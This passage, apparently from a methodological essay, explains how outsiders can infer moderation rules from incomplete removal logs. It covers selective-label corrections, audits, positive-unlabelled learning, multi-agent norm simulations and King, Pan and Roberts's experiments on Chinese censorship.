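| Copying full demonstrations | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
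| Takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

Copying demonstrations never produced a car that reliably avoided collisions. The method that ignored silence learned to avoid them reliably with half as much driving as the method that used silence, but its car weaved from side to side. It had learned mostly from emergency corrections and had few examples of ordinary driving. A moderation model that learns only from removals and their explanations might likewise become good at describing violations without learning what a normal discussion looks like.

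Silence is informative here because the supervisor watches the car all the time. On Reddit, silence usually means that no moderator looked at the comment. If a program treated every surviving comment in the running example as good enough, it would label 546 of the 600 violations as good and 54 as bad, and learn that violations are usually acceptable. If it counted silence only where a moderator had reviewed the comment, it would label 6 violations as good and 54 as bad.

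Spencer and colleagues varied the supervisor's strictness in simulation. The car didn't learn to drive well when the supervisor hardly ever intervened. When the supervisor intervened constantly, the car saw too few of its own mistakes, and learning took more of the supervisor's time. In another simulation, a supervisor that scored similar situations inconsistently limited how well the learner could do. Disagreement within a moderation team may have the same effect, and collecting more of the team's decisions wouldn't necessarily help.

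### Groups that learn from each other's punishments

Spencer and colleagues' car had one supervisor, who already knew what was acceptable. In many groups, people learn the norms and enforce them at the same time. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) simulated such groups in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. A sanction is a visible punishment or sign of disapproval that follows an act. The simulated agents could sanction one another by zapping with a beam, and every agent received a record of who had zapped whom and what the zapper had seen.

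Each agent trained its own classifier on this record to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove of what another agent was doing. The researchers also gave the agents a motive to punish in line with the group, but did not specify which behaviour was wrong.

They tested the agents in two games in which everyone benefits from cooperation but each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. Groups developed norms that reduced free-riding and coordinated their efforts, and their members earned more as a result. Each norm began when a few agents happened to punish the same behaviour early in training. Others learned to predict and copy the punishment, and the pattern spread. Different accidents could lead to a different norm, and the one a group settles on need not be the best available. An outsider therefore can't conclude from an accurate list of what a group punishes alone that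 the rules serve a purpose.

Vinitsky and colleagues also count silence as approval, but only when an agent could have punished another and didn't. In their games, this means the other agent was within range of the beam. That is roughly like a moderator having the comment on screen, which is a much better basis for inferring approval than the fact that a comment is still up. But their agents could see every such opportunity and the behaviour it concerned, while outsiders on Reddit see neither approvals nor the text of removed comments.

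The meaning of a sanction can be uncertain too. Vinitsky and colleagues compare their model to drivers honking at each other, and a honk may be a warning instead of a reproach. In the simulation, all the agents know which acts count as sanctions, but someone reading a subreddit has to work out whether a downvote means "against the rules" or "I disagree".

#### Learning norms without punishment

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated agents that learn norms by watching how others behave, without needing to see anyone punished. Each agent assumes that the group shares a set of norms and that most members comply with them while pursuing their own desires. It starts with a range of possible prohibitions and obligations and adjusts its confidence in each as it watches. A prohibition becomes more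 plausible when others pass up something they would have liked, and less plausible when many of them do what it forbids.

Newcomers to an established group quickly learned its norms this way. Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the norms also came to agree on them. The norms they sustained included limits on using a shared resource and payment for work that benefited everyone. The assumption that shared norms exist is partly self-fulfilling, because agents who expect a norm start to follow it, which gives others evidence of it.

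This is closer to a real newcomer's situation than the robot demonstrations are, because the agents allow for some violations and for members who are themselves unsure of the rules. It also suggests how a group could maintain a passive norm without any removals. But the agents still need an idea of what others want, and they consider only rules from a range that the researchers defined. An agent that assumes shared norms may also mistake a common habit for a norm, like the outsider who concludes that row C is forbidden because everyone goes round by the top.

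#### Pointless rules

Some rules in an enforcement record may not prevent harm. *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement and Compliance Behaviors* (Köster et al., 2020) simulates agents that gather berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect after a delay, so an agent struggles to connect its poor health with what it ate. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo and other agents could punish it. Immediate punishment is easier to learn from than delayed illness, and these groups did better than groups without a taboo.

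The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents in these groups learned to punish violations and comply with the taboos faster and more reliably, and the groups did better in the middle stages of training, even though the agents lost a source of food and spent time punishing each other for eating it. The extra violations gave them more practice at punishing, and the skill carried over to the useful taboo.

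These agents had less to infer than those in the other two simulations. The researchers wrote the classification of right and wrong behaviour by hand, so the agents learned to enforce and obey it without having to discover it. Vinitsky and colleagues make this point about a later version of the work.

| Simulation | What the agents learn from | Where the norm comes from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
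| Vinitsky and colleagues | A public record of punishments and of chances to punish that agents didn't take | Accidents early in training that others copy | Less free-riding and higher rewards |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | What other agents do and refrain from doing | Existing members, or beliefs that converge | Newcomers learn the norms quickly |
| Köster and colleagues | Punishments they give and receive, and the effects of berries | The researchers | A pointless taboo speeds up learning to enforce a useful one |

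A rule against comments that only say thanks may work like the taboo on the harmless berry, giving moderators and members frequent, low-stakes practice at enforcing rules. Nobody seems to have tested this on real communities, and moderators who complain about their workload might not want more practice. But an outsider shouldn't discard an inferred rule just because it seems pointless.

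## Correcting for posts that nobody reviewed

In the running example, moderators judged only 400 of the 10,000 comments. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the correct answer is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. The usual example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime only if a judge releases them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a program trained on past bail cases learns how likely an outcome is among released defendants, which may be quite different from the likelihood among all defendants.

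Reports and filters do the selecting in moderation, and they mostly pick out the worse comments. Moderators removed 60 of the 400 comments they reviewed, or 15 percent. Suppose they would judge the other 9,600 just as they judged those 400, removing 90 percent of the violations and 6 in every 340 of the rest. They would then remove about 646 more, for a total of 706, or 7.1 percent of all comments. An outsider who took the reviewed comments as typical would guess more than twice that. (A real outsider couldn't know the 7.1 percent, but here it gives us something to check each remedy against.)

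### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious remedy is to assume nothing about the missing judgements. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how this leads to a range instead of a single estimate. At one extreme, moderators would approve every unreviewed comment, and at the other they would remove every one:

P(removed) ≤ share moderators would remove ≤ P(removed) + P(unreviewed).

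In the example, the range runs from 0.6 to 96.6 percent. Its width, 96 points, equals the share of comments that nobody reviewed. A log ten times as long would give the same range, because it would contain ten times as many unreviewed comments. An outsider who can't see approvals has to raise the upper end to 100 percent.

Such a range is hard to use. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran helped propose similarly cautious ranges for unanswered survey questions, but he later decided they were too wide to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should report the wide range anyway and then show how much each further assumption narrows it. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. In this case, assuming that the unreviewed comments resemble the reviewed ones gives an exact but wrong answer, 15 percent.

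A weaker assumption is that unreviewed comments are, on average, no worse than reviewed ones. The upper end then falls to 15 percent, and the range of 0.6 to 15 percent contains the right answer. This assumption is fairly plausible, because Samory found that approved comments are angrier and more toxic than unreviewed ones. The assumption could fail in a community where people have learned to respell a banned slur so that no filter catches it.

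Researchers often try to correct for this by reweighting, which counts each reviewed comment more heavily the less likely it was to be reviewed. Suppose moderators review 300 of 2,000 comments in busy threads and remove 48, and review 100 of 8,000 in quiet threads and remove 12. Applying each removal rate to all the comments in its kind of thread gives 320 + 960 = 1,280 removals, or 12.8 percent of all comments. That is closer to 7.1 percent than the unweighted 15 percent, but still far off, because people report the worse comments within each kind of thread. Reweighting also needs some reviewed cases of every kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If judges release none of these defendants, there are no outcomes for them to reweight.

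#### Comparing two filters without the missing answers

Sometimes a comparison doesn't depend on the missing judgements. Suppose the example community wants to replace its filter. On the 400 reviewed comments, the old filter makes 80 mistakes and the new one makes 30. On the 9,600 unreviewed comments, the two filters disagree only 40 times. Even if the new filter is wrong all 40 times, it makes 10 fewer mistakes overall.

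*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves a more general result for two groups of people, such as newcomers and regulars on a forum. The hardest test for a replacement rule assumes that the existing rule was right in every unreviewed case. If some replacement passes this test for both groups without widening the gap in how often the rule acts against each, the paper's method constructs one that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the right answers in those cases are. The October 2026 draft is theoretical, with applications still to come. On a forum where 96 percent of comments are unreviewed, only small changes could pass the test. If the two filters had disagreed on 60 unreviewed comments, the test could not have shown which was more accurate.

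### A random audit

Moderators can fill the gap directly by judging a random sample of the comments they missed. Suppose they look at 200 of the 9,600 and would remove 13. The rate among unreviewed comments is then 6.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 10 percent. Adding the removals already in the log gives

0.006 + 0.96 × 0.065 = 0.068,

or about 6.8 percent of all comments. Two hundred judgements have shrunk a range of 96 points to one of less than seven. The outsider no longer has to assume that the examined comments are typical of the unreviewed ones, because the random draw makes them so, apart from chance.

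The audit measures what moderators would remove, including their mistakes. At the error rates in the example, about three of the 13 comments would be acceptable. Moderators may also judge more carefully when they know they are taking part in an audit. Mixing the sampled comments into the ordinary queue would avoid that, but moderators might then assume somebody had reported the comments and judge them more harshly.

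A small audit is also likely to miss rare violations. If one comment in 1,000 contains a certain slur, a sample of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of including any. Sampling suspicious comments more heavily helps. Suppose a language model flags 80 percent of the comments moderators would remove and 10 percent of the others. It would flag about 1,410 of the unreviewed comments, and moderators would remove about 37 percent of those. If moderators judge 100 flagged and 100 unflagged comments, and the researcher weights each result by the size of its group, the estimate is about as precise as one from a simple audit of 380 comments. The sample would also contain about 38 comments that moderators would remove, compared with 13 in a simple audit of 200, which helps in training or testing a classifier. This works even if the model is biased, because the model affects only which comments are sampled,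 and the estimate is based on the moderators' judgements.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Outsiders usually can't arrange an audit. With only removed and surviving comments, they can treat the removed ones as known violations and the rest as a mixture. Training a classifier on data of this kind is called positive-unlabelled learning. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a simple method for it in 2008, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that every positive case, here every violation, has the same chance *c* of receiving a label. If moderators remove only violations, then

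P(removed | *x*) = *c* × P(violation | *x*),

so

P(violation | *x*) = P(removed | *x*) / *c*.

In the running example, *c* is 0.09, so a comment with a 4.5 percent chance of removal has a 50 percent chance of being a violation. An ordinary classifier would label it acceptable because 4.5 percent is far below 50 percent. Dividing by *c* doesn't change how the classifier ranks comments, only the threshold for labeling one a violation.

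Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by training a classifier to predict labels and averaging its output over labelled cases that it didn't see in training. A comment that is certainly a violation should get a predicted removal probability of *c*. The method requires violations to be easy to tell from other comments. If many removed comments are borderline, the average will be too low. For example, if *c* is 0.09 but an outsider estimates it as 0.06, 54 correct removals would lead to an estimate of 900 violations instead of the true 600.

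#### When removal rates differ

The assumption that *c* is constant is hard to defend for moderation, because moderators in Park, Seering and Bernstein's study removed pornographic links much more often than slurs. Suppose 60 of the example's 600 violations are pornographic links, and moderators remove 30 of those and 24 of the other 540. The overall removal rate is still 0.09.

| | Links | Other violations |
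|---|---|---|
| Violations | 60 | 540 |
| Removed | 30 | 24 |
| Chance of removal | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| Estimated probability of a violation, using *c* = 0.09 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

All 600 comments are certain violations, so both estimates should be 1. The outsider would notice the error in 5.6, since a probability can't exceed 1. They could easily miss the error in 0.49, which is a plausible probability but gives an obvious insult only about an even chance of being a violation.

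Some newer methods let *c* vary with the comment. This brings back the problem with the equation for removals, where the data determine only the product of two factors. Separating them requires a variable that affects whether moderators see a comment but is unrelated to whether it breaks the rule, such as the number of moderators online.

#### When some removals are mistakes

Elkan and Noto's method also treats every removal as a true violation. In the example, dividing all 60 removals by 0.09 gives 667 violations instead of 600. If *m* is the share of acceptable comments that moderators remove by mistake, the corrected formula is

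P(violation | *x*) = (P(removed | *x*) − *m*) / (*c* − *m*).

Here *m* is only 6 in 9,400, but it matters more as members learn the rule, because mistakes then make up a larger share of the removals. If members post 60 violations instead of 600, the simple formula gives about 127, more than double the true number.

The corrected formula assumes that every acceptable comment is equally likely to be removed by mistake. A badly written filter makes its mistakes on comments that contain particular strings, as when AutoModerator removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes missing labels from labels that measure the wrong thing. Even if an outsider recovered all of the "tren" filter's missing decisions, those decisions would not show what moderators think of the word "entrenched".

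### Differences between moderators

A comment that one moderator never opens might have been reviewed if a colleague had been on duty. Economists treat this kind of chance variation as a natural experiment, and call the thing that varies, here the moderator on duty, an instrumental variable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out when this works for selective labels, where only some cases are labeled. The decision-makers must differ in which cases they examine, chance must determine who gets which case (at least among cases with the same recorded features), and a case's true label must not depend on who got the case.

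Suppose two moderators are each randomly assigned 1,000 comments from the same community. One follows the reports. The other reads new threads from the top and avoids arguments.

| | Follows reports | Reads new threads |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 100 | 900 |
| Removed | 65 | 20 |
| Approved | 35 | 880 |
| Unreviewed | 900 | 100 |
| Possible share to remove | 6.5–96.5% | 2–12% |

Because the comments were split between the moderators by chance, the true share should be about the same in both sets and must lie in both ranges, which leaves 6.5 to 12 percent. The lower end comes from the moderator who read very little, because that moderator found so many violations. Manski gives a similar medical example, in which three clinicians' records put a survival rate between 40 and 70 percent, 20 and 60 percent, and 50 and 100 percent. Together they leave 50 to 60 percent, and neither end comes from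 the narrowest range.

Getting a single number takes a further assumption. For two moderators A and B, the formula in Chen and colleagues amounts to

share to remove = (removed by A − removed by B) / (reviewed by A − reviewed by B),

with everything measured as a share of the comments each one covers. If A reviews 60 percent and removes 5.8 percent, while B reviews 20 percent and removes 3 percent, the answer is 2.8/40, or 7 percent. That is the removal rate among the extra comments A reads, and it equals the rate for all comments only if the extra ones are typical. More precisely, differences in how likely the two are to review a comment must be unrelated to whether it deserves removal. The moderators in the table plainly fail this test, since one looks for trouble and the other avoids it. The formula gives them −5.6 percent.

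The researchers tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, let a hidden factor influence their decisions, and concealed the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. Classifiers trained with ranges tended to predict repayment better than those trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held. The researchers suggest this is because the formula is unstable, since it divides one estimate by another. Both approaches improved more on ordinary training as the hidden factor grew stronger.

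Moderation meets these conditions less well than lending does. Moderators choose what to open, and those in different time zones see different members. Whether a comment gets removed also depends partly on the moderator, whereas a borrower repays or defaults regardless of which officer approved the loan. If the moderator who follows reports is stricter, the lower end of 6.5 percent reflects that person's taste rather than the team's standard. A team could fix both problems by assigning comments to moderators at random and having a colleague judge the reviewed ones again without knowing the first decision.

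### Consistency among experts

Some kinds of cases never get a label because every expert handles them the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose inferring the missing labels from that agreement. They studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. An investigation may end with the child being placed outside the home, but nobody learns the outcome of a call workers reject. If a model predicts that workers would investigate a kind of call less than 5 percent of the time, the method counts those calls as not needing a placement. On the real data this hardly changed performance, since few calls were rejected with that much confidence.

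*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) adds a check that experts really agree, because a confident prediction may rest on one worker who happens to take all the calls of a certain kind. For each expert, the researchers calculate how much the prediction would change if that expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They trust the prediction only if many experts support it or if no single expert can change it much.

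They tested this on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but in the simulation older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Combined |
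|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, except for guessing about one kind of patient | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Accurate, except for being wrong about that kind 72% of the time | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees nearly all the women and turns them away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
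| All turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

Combining the sources helped even when the experts were unreliable, because their mistakes were rarely consistent. But when all the experts shared an absolute prejudice, the method treated it as expertise. The simulations included every patient's outcome, so the gains came from accounting for needs that hospital admission doesn't capture rather than from filling in missing outcomes.

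The idea is sound for moderation if the agreement comes from actual decisions. If ten moderators have each removed every link to a certain site that they came across, the links they missed are very probably violations too. But the survival of a kind of comment doesn't show that moderators agree to allow it, because they may never have seen those comments, whereas hotline workers hear every call they reject. The check for a single dominant expert would also be useful on Reddit, since AutoModerator is perfectly consistent about "tren" but is only one account.

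If an outsider wants to learn the rule as it is enforced, a prejudice that all the moderators share is part of that rule. It is a source of error only if the outsider wants to learn what the moderators intend or what members think is right.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own guess, used in training as if it were a real answer. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, apply pseudo-labels to medical records in which untested patients count as healthy. Treating every surviving comment as acceptable is the same as counting those patients as healthy.

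Their method first trains a model on the tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's probability of illness. It then retrains on everyone, using the estimates as labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. In each round it lowers the estimates for untested patients, with larger reductions for the kinds of patients doctors usually test. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the adjustment leaves the original estimate unchanged.

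In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other although that group was only half as likely to be ill. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. Pseudo-labels raised this to 0.787, but training on the tested patients alone did better, at 0.815. Pseudo-labels were more reliable across the simulated patterns of illness, with a lowest AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training on tested patients alone. The researchers also took records of 5,301 patients, some of whom developed sepsis, and hid labels according to simulated testing policies. Pseudo-labels gave a median AUC of 0.620, which was better than training on tested patients alone and close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label.

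The comparison suggests that an outsider who has approvals should start with the simple option of training only on reviewed comments. Pseudo-labels are worth adding when the reviewed comments are few or cover an unrepresentative selection of subjects. Chang and Wiens also tested a form of positive-unlabelled learning that lets *c* vary. It did worse than their method, and they point out that it doesn't use confirmed negatives, which in a moderation log would be the approvals.

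### Ratings by a language model

A language model can rate every comment, reviewed or not, and its ratings can narrow the worst-case range without replacing the missing judgements. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong developed this method in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) for customer-service chats, after which only some customers leave a score. The ratings can be inaccurate or biased, as long as they are unrelated to who responds among customers with the same true opinion and the same recorded features. In tests that combined real conversations with simulated elements, the ratings narrowed the ranges by about 89 percent.

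In the running example, suppose again that the model flags 80 percent of the comments moderators would remove and 10 percent of the rest. The outsider can estimate both rates from the reviewed comments. The model also flags 14.7 percent of the unreviewed ones. If *p* is the share of those that moderators would remove, then

0.147 = 0.80*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of 6.7 percent, the right answer. With only two possible judgements and an informative rating, the range shrinks to a single number.

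But it is doubtful that moderation meets this requirement. Customers decide whether to leave a score for their own reasons, whereas people report a comment because of the same words the model uses to classify it. Since approved comments tend to be more toxic than unreviewed ones, a model might flag 10 percent of the acceptable comments that moderators reviewed but only 5 percent of those they didn't. It would then flag about 10.05 percent of all unreviewed comments, and the same calculation would put *p* at less than 0.1 percent. The outsider would conclude that moderators had missed almost no unacceptable comments, when they had missed about 646.

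Chen and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis that widens the range according to how badly the requirement might fail. They also advise asking the model about the outcome itself and avoiding traits that might affect who responds. On a forum, that would mean asking whether a comment breaks a particular rule instead of how angry it sounds. A small random audit would show whether the model's error rates are the same for reviewed and unreviewed comments.

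### Disputes that reach trial

Legal scholars have argued over a similar problem since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein published *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Most disputes settle before trial, because both sides can see who would win and a trial is expensive. Those that go to court tend to be close cases, in which the two sides predicted different outcomes. If both sides have the same amount at stake and predict fairly accurately, plaintiffs should win about half of all trials whether the law favours them or not, so we could learn almost nothing about the law from the share they win.

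Human moderators may also see mostly close cases if filters catch the blatant violations and nobody reports harmless comments. In the logs that Li and colleagues collected, 51 percent of human moderators' keep-or-remove decisions were removals. A very strict team and a very lenient one could both end up near half, so this figure doesn't show that the moderators were somewhere in between. The figure need not be exactly half, though, because reporting a comment takes almost no effort and involves no negotiation.

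Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee replied in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is only partial. Some lopsided disputes reach trial, so a change in the law still changes the share of trials that plaintiffs win, though by less than if every dispute went to court. They show that this can hold in Priest and Klein's model and in models where one side knows more than the other.

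When teams review many borderline comments, their removal rates can understate how much they differ in strictness. Suppose comments are spread evenly on a scale of rudeness from 0 to 100, and a strict team removes everything above 40 while a lenient one removes everything above 60. If both judged every comment, the strict team would remove 60 percent and the lenient team 40 percent. If each judged only comments near its own cutoff, both would remove about half. Now suppose each judges 100 comments near its cutoff and 100 drawn at random. The strict team removes about 50 + 60 = 110 of the 200, or 55 percent, and the lenient team about 50 + 40 = 90, or 45 percent. The difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10, but an outsider can still tell which team is stricter.

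Comparing removal rates among reviewed comments is reasonable when the communities select comments for review in similar ways. The comparison is riskier when one community has a much better filter, since that would change the mix of comments its human moderators see.

### Choosing a remedy

| What the outsider has | Suitable remedy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and surviving comments only | Worst-case bounds, or positive-unlabelled learning for one kind of violation at a time | *c* needs an outside estimate if many violations are borderline |
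| A log with approvals | Training on reviewed comments, with pseudo-labels if there are few | Reviewed comments may be unlike the rest |
| A log that identifies moderators, who get comments more or less at random | Overlapping ranges | Moderators may apply different standards |
| Several moderators' decisions on very similar comments | Expert consistency | They may share a prejudice, or a bot may account for the agreement |
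| Two filters that seldom disagree | The worst-case comparison | It is inconclusive if they disagree often |
| Moderators willing to judge a sample | A random audit, weighted towards comments that a model flags | Rare violations may not turn up |

The audit is the best choice wherever moderators will cooperate, partly because it makes some of the other remedies usable. In the example, moderators removed 13 of the 200 sampled comments, which implies that they would remove about 624 of all the unreviewed comments. Adding the 60 they have already removed gives 684, so they catch about 8.8 percent of the comments they would remove if they saw them. An outsider could use that figure as *c*. Estimating *c* separately for links, slurs and insults would take a larger audit, and moderators would probably agree to that only if the results also helped them find what they were missing.

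## Testing an inferred rule by experiment

Researchers usually test an inferred rule by fitting it to some of the logged comments and checking its predictions on the rest. This detects a rule that works only on the comments it was fitted to, but not one that reflects gaps in the log, because the test comments have the same gaps.

Suppose a community's moderators object to all insults, whether to members or politicians. Members report insults to themselves but seldom report insults to politicians. In the test data, moderators have removed 25 of 50 insults to members and 1 of 50 insults to politicians. The correct rule, "no insults", flags all 100 and gets an F1 score of 0.41. The wrong rule, "no insults to members", flags 50 and scores 0.66. A larger log would only make the wrong rule look more certain. To find out which rule is right, someone has to show the moderators insults to politicians.

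### Inferring what Chinese censors remove

The fullest case of inference followed by experiment concerns Chinese social media. Websites there employ their own censors, and the government can fine or close a site that ignores its guidelines. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tried to infer the censors' aim from the posts that censors removed. In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 websites before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. With some further collections, the study covered 11,382,221 posts. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall, most of them within 24 hours.

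King and colleagues proposed that censors remove posts about events with "collective action potential", whichever side the posts take. The more obvious hypothesis was that censors remove criticism of the state. Events with collective action potential involve crowds or protests offline, people who have organised them before, or the kind of nationalist feeling that has led to them. Under this proposal, censors would remove a post about such an event even if it didn't call for action.

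The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posts and identified the event behind each one. Two people independently sorted the events into types and agreed on 86 of the 87. For events with collective action potential, the removal rate averaged 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at quieter times. It averaged 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

They then compared critical and supportive posts. Censors removed about 80 percent of each kind when the posts concerned three collective action events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei and protests in Inner Mongolia, and about 10 percent of each kind when they concerned the one-child policy, corruption or food prices. One removed post praised the government's record on housing and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings. A post that accused a named city government of greed and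 immorality stayed up.

The rule also covered an event with no political content. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation started a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about it. The pattern had two exceptions, pornography and criticism of the censors, which censors removed at a high rate all the time.

King and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what people decided not to write or what filters stopped before publication. Filtering alone could have produced their result. Suppose people submit 100 critical and 100 supportive posts about a policy. A filter stops 40 of the critical posts and 10 of the supportive ones, and censors later remove a tenth of each kind that gets published. Anyone who sees only published posts will find the same removal rate for both kinds, although the filter and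 the censors together have blocked or removed 46 critical posts and only 19 supportive ones.

### Submitting posts at random

To close that gap, the same researchers submitted 1,200 posts of their own in three rounds between April and July 2013. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, made up of 97 of China's top blogging sites and its three largest microblogs. Native speakers wrote each post by hand, modelling it on real posts that had survived or that censors had removed.

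Each post supported or criticised the government over either a current collective action event or a current policy story. Each account supported the government on one subject and criticised it on the other, so that no account contradicted itself about the same event. The researchers randomised which subject each account supported the government on, the order of the posts and the events they discussed. The same assistants wrote all four kinds of post and used the same keywords, so neither writing style nor a single trigger word should explain a difference between the kinds.

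Censors blocked or removed posts about collective action events 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about policy. Whether a post supported the government made no consistent difference. The estimated difference was above zero for six of the 12 events and below zero for the other six, and all but one estimate had a margin of error that included zero. This even scatter is more convincing than the estimate for any single policy event, because with about 75 posts per event, chance could hide a difference of 15 or 20 points.

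Randomisation supports the finding about criticism better than the one about collective action. The researchers could randomly assign whether a post about an event praised the government, but not whether the event involved collective action. They had only four collective action events: a self-immolation over Tibet, a village's protest over land, a new album by Ai Weiwei and a deadly clash in Xinjiang. These differ from a comparison event such as fines for running yellow lights in many ways besides their potential to draw a crowd.

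King and colleagues therefore looked at real posts on the same sensitive subjects that didn't involve protest. Censors removed 12 percent of posts in a burst about a woman's marriage in Tibet, 10 percent of jokes about a Xinjiang office with a 54-character name, and 6 percent of posts about Ai Weiwei and other artists with their cats. The subjects alone evidently didn't trigger heavy censorship, though these posts were much more innocuous than most discussion of Tibet or Xinjiang.

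The researchers also tested the limits of the rule by submitting 200 posts about a protest that had spread only online and about demonstrations in Hong Kong. Censors treated them much like posts about ordinary policy, which suggests that the rule concerns crowds on the streets of mainland China.

### Posts held before publication

Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some submissions for review. They held 40 percent of everything the researchers submitted, and 63 percent of the held posts, or about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared. Sites could also block an account. The 2013 collection could not have included any of these cases because it began with published posts.

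This hidden stage did not explain the main result. Automatic review accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the extra censorship of collective action posts, with a margin of error from −0.7 to 1.6. The filters mostly relied on crude keyword matching and, if anything, held supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones. For example, posts that praised a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more than posts that attacked it. Human censors then read the held posts and corrected many of the filters' mistakes.

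To learn about the tools, King and colleagues also set up their own forum, open only to the research team. They bought a web address, rented space on a server in China and installed one of the most popular forum programs. The program could hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day, but these features were off until the site's owner turned them on. The company's support staff explained how other customers kept the government satisfied. They recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese websites employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

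This freedom of choice helps explain why earlier studies of different sites found conflicting lists of banned words. Government-run sites held the largest share of submissions and private sites the smallest. The researchers suggest this is because a government employee can lose their job for letting a dangerous post through, while a private site needs posts to attract users. An outsider who studied only one site's filter could easily mistake that site's caution for the government's rule.

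### Challenges to the finding

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out that many posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to criticise policy proposals. The analysis therefore combined criticism the government had asked for with criticism it hadn't. They reanalysed the study's aggregate data, examined censorship directives and worked through a statistical thought experiment, and concluded that only a more conservative version of the thesis holds. Someone studying a subreddit whose moderators open a yearly thread for complaints could make the same mistake by collecting posts that week and concluding that the moderators generally tolerate complaints.

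Their objection concerns the 2013 data, but random assignment wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. If the government is inviting comments on a policy, it will tolerate criticism of that policy whoever writes it. The experiment also found no effect of criticism on whether posts about protests were censored, and the government had presumably not invited comments on protests. This only partly answers the objection, because censors who want to remove a whole subject have little reason to distinguish between opinions about it.

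*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites two studies in which negative sentiment was the strongest predictor of censorship. But the negative tone may not have caused the censorship, since negative posts may be more likely to be about protests.

The rule may also depend on who is posting. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, analysed leaked documents from a social media company and found that its decisions to report people to the government often depended more on their influence than on what they had written. Reporting a user is a different decision from removing a post, but the experiment could not have detected a stricter rule for influential people because it used newly created accounts, which presumably had few followers.

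Finally, the rule may have changed. After President Xi Jinping visited a steamed-bun shop in December 2013, censors removed 18 percent of the posts about the visit that criticised him and 14 percent of those that supported him, a difference within the margin of error. In *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 report for a US government commission, Green, Sprott and colleagues describe criticism of central Party leaders as subject to "absolute censorship". They relied chiefly on official documents, which are better evidence of the Party's intentions than of actual removal rates. A new experiment could show whether censors now treat criticism of Xi differently, but it would be riskier than in 2013.

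### Matched pairs

A cheaper test is to ask the people who enforce a rule to judge invented cases. Shao (2018) did this with about 60 Chinese media professionals in *Dilemma of Criticism*. The study used a conjoint design, which varies several features of a case so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. The participants tended to block challenges to the Party's leading role and tolerate complaints about the government's performance. They were far more likely to censor content that combined the two. Researchers who put both kinds of criticism in one category could miss this distinction.

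The simplest experiment for a subreddit uses matched pairs of comments that differ in one feature. To test the two rules about insults, a researcher could write 40 insults, each in two versions, one addressed to a member and the other to a politician. Moderators would judge both versions, mixed in with ordinary comments and spaced far enough apart that the moderators don't notice the pairing.

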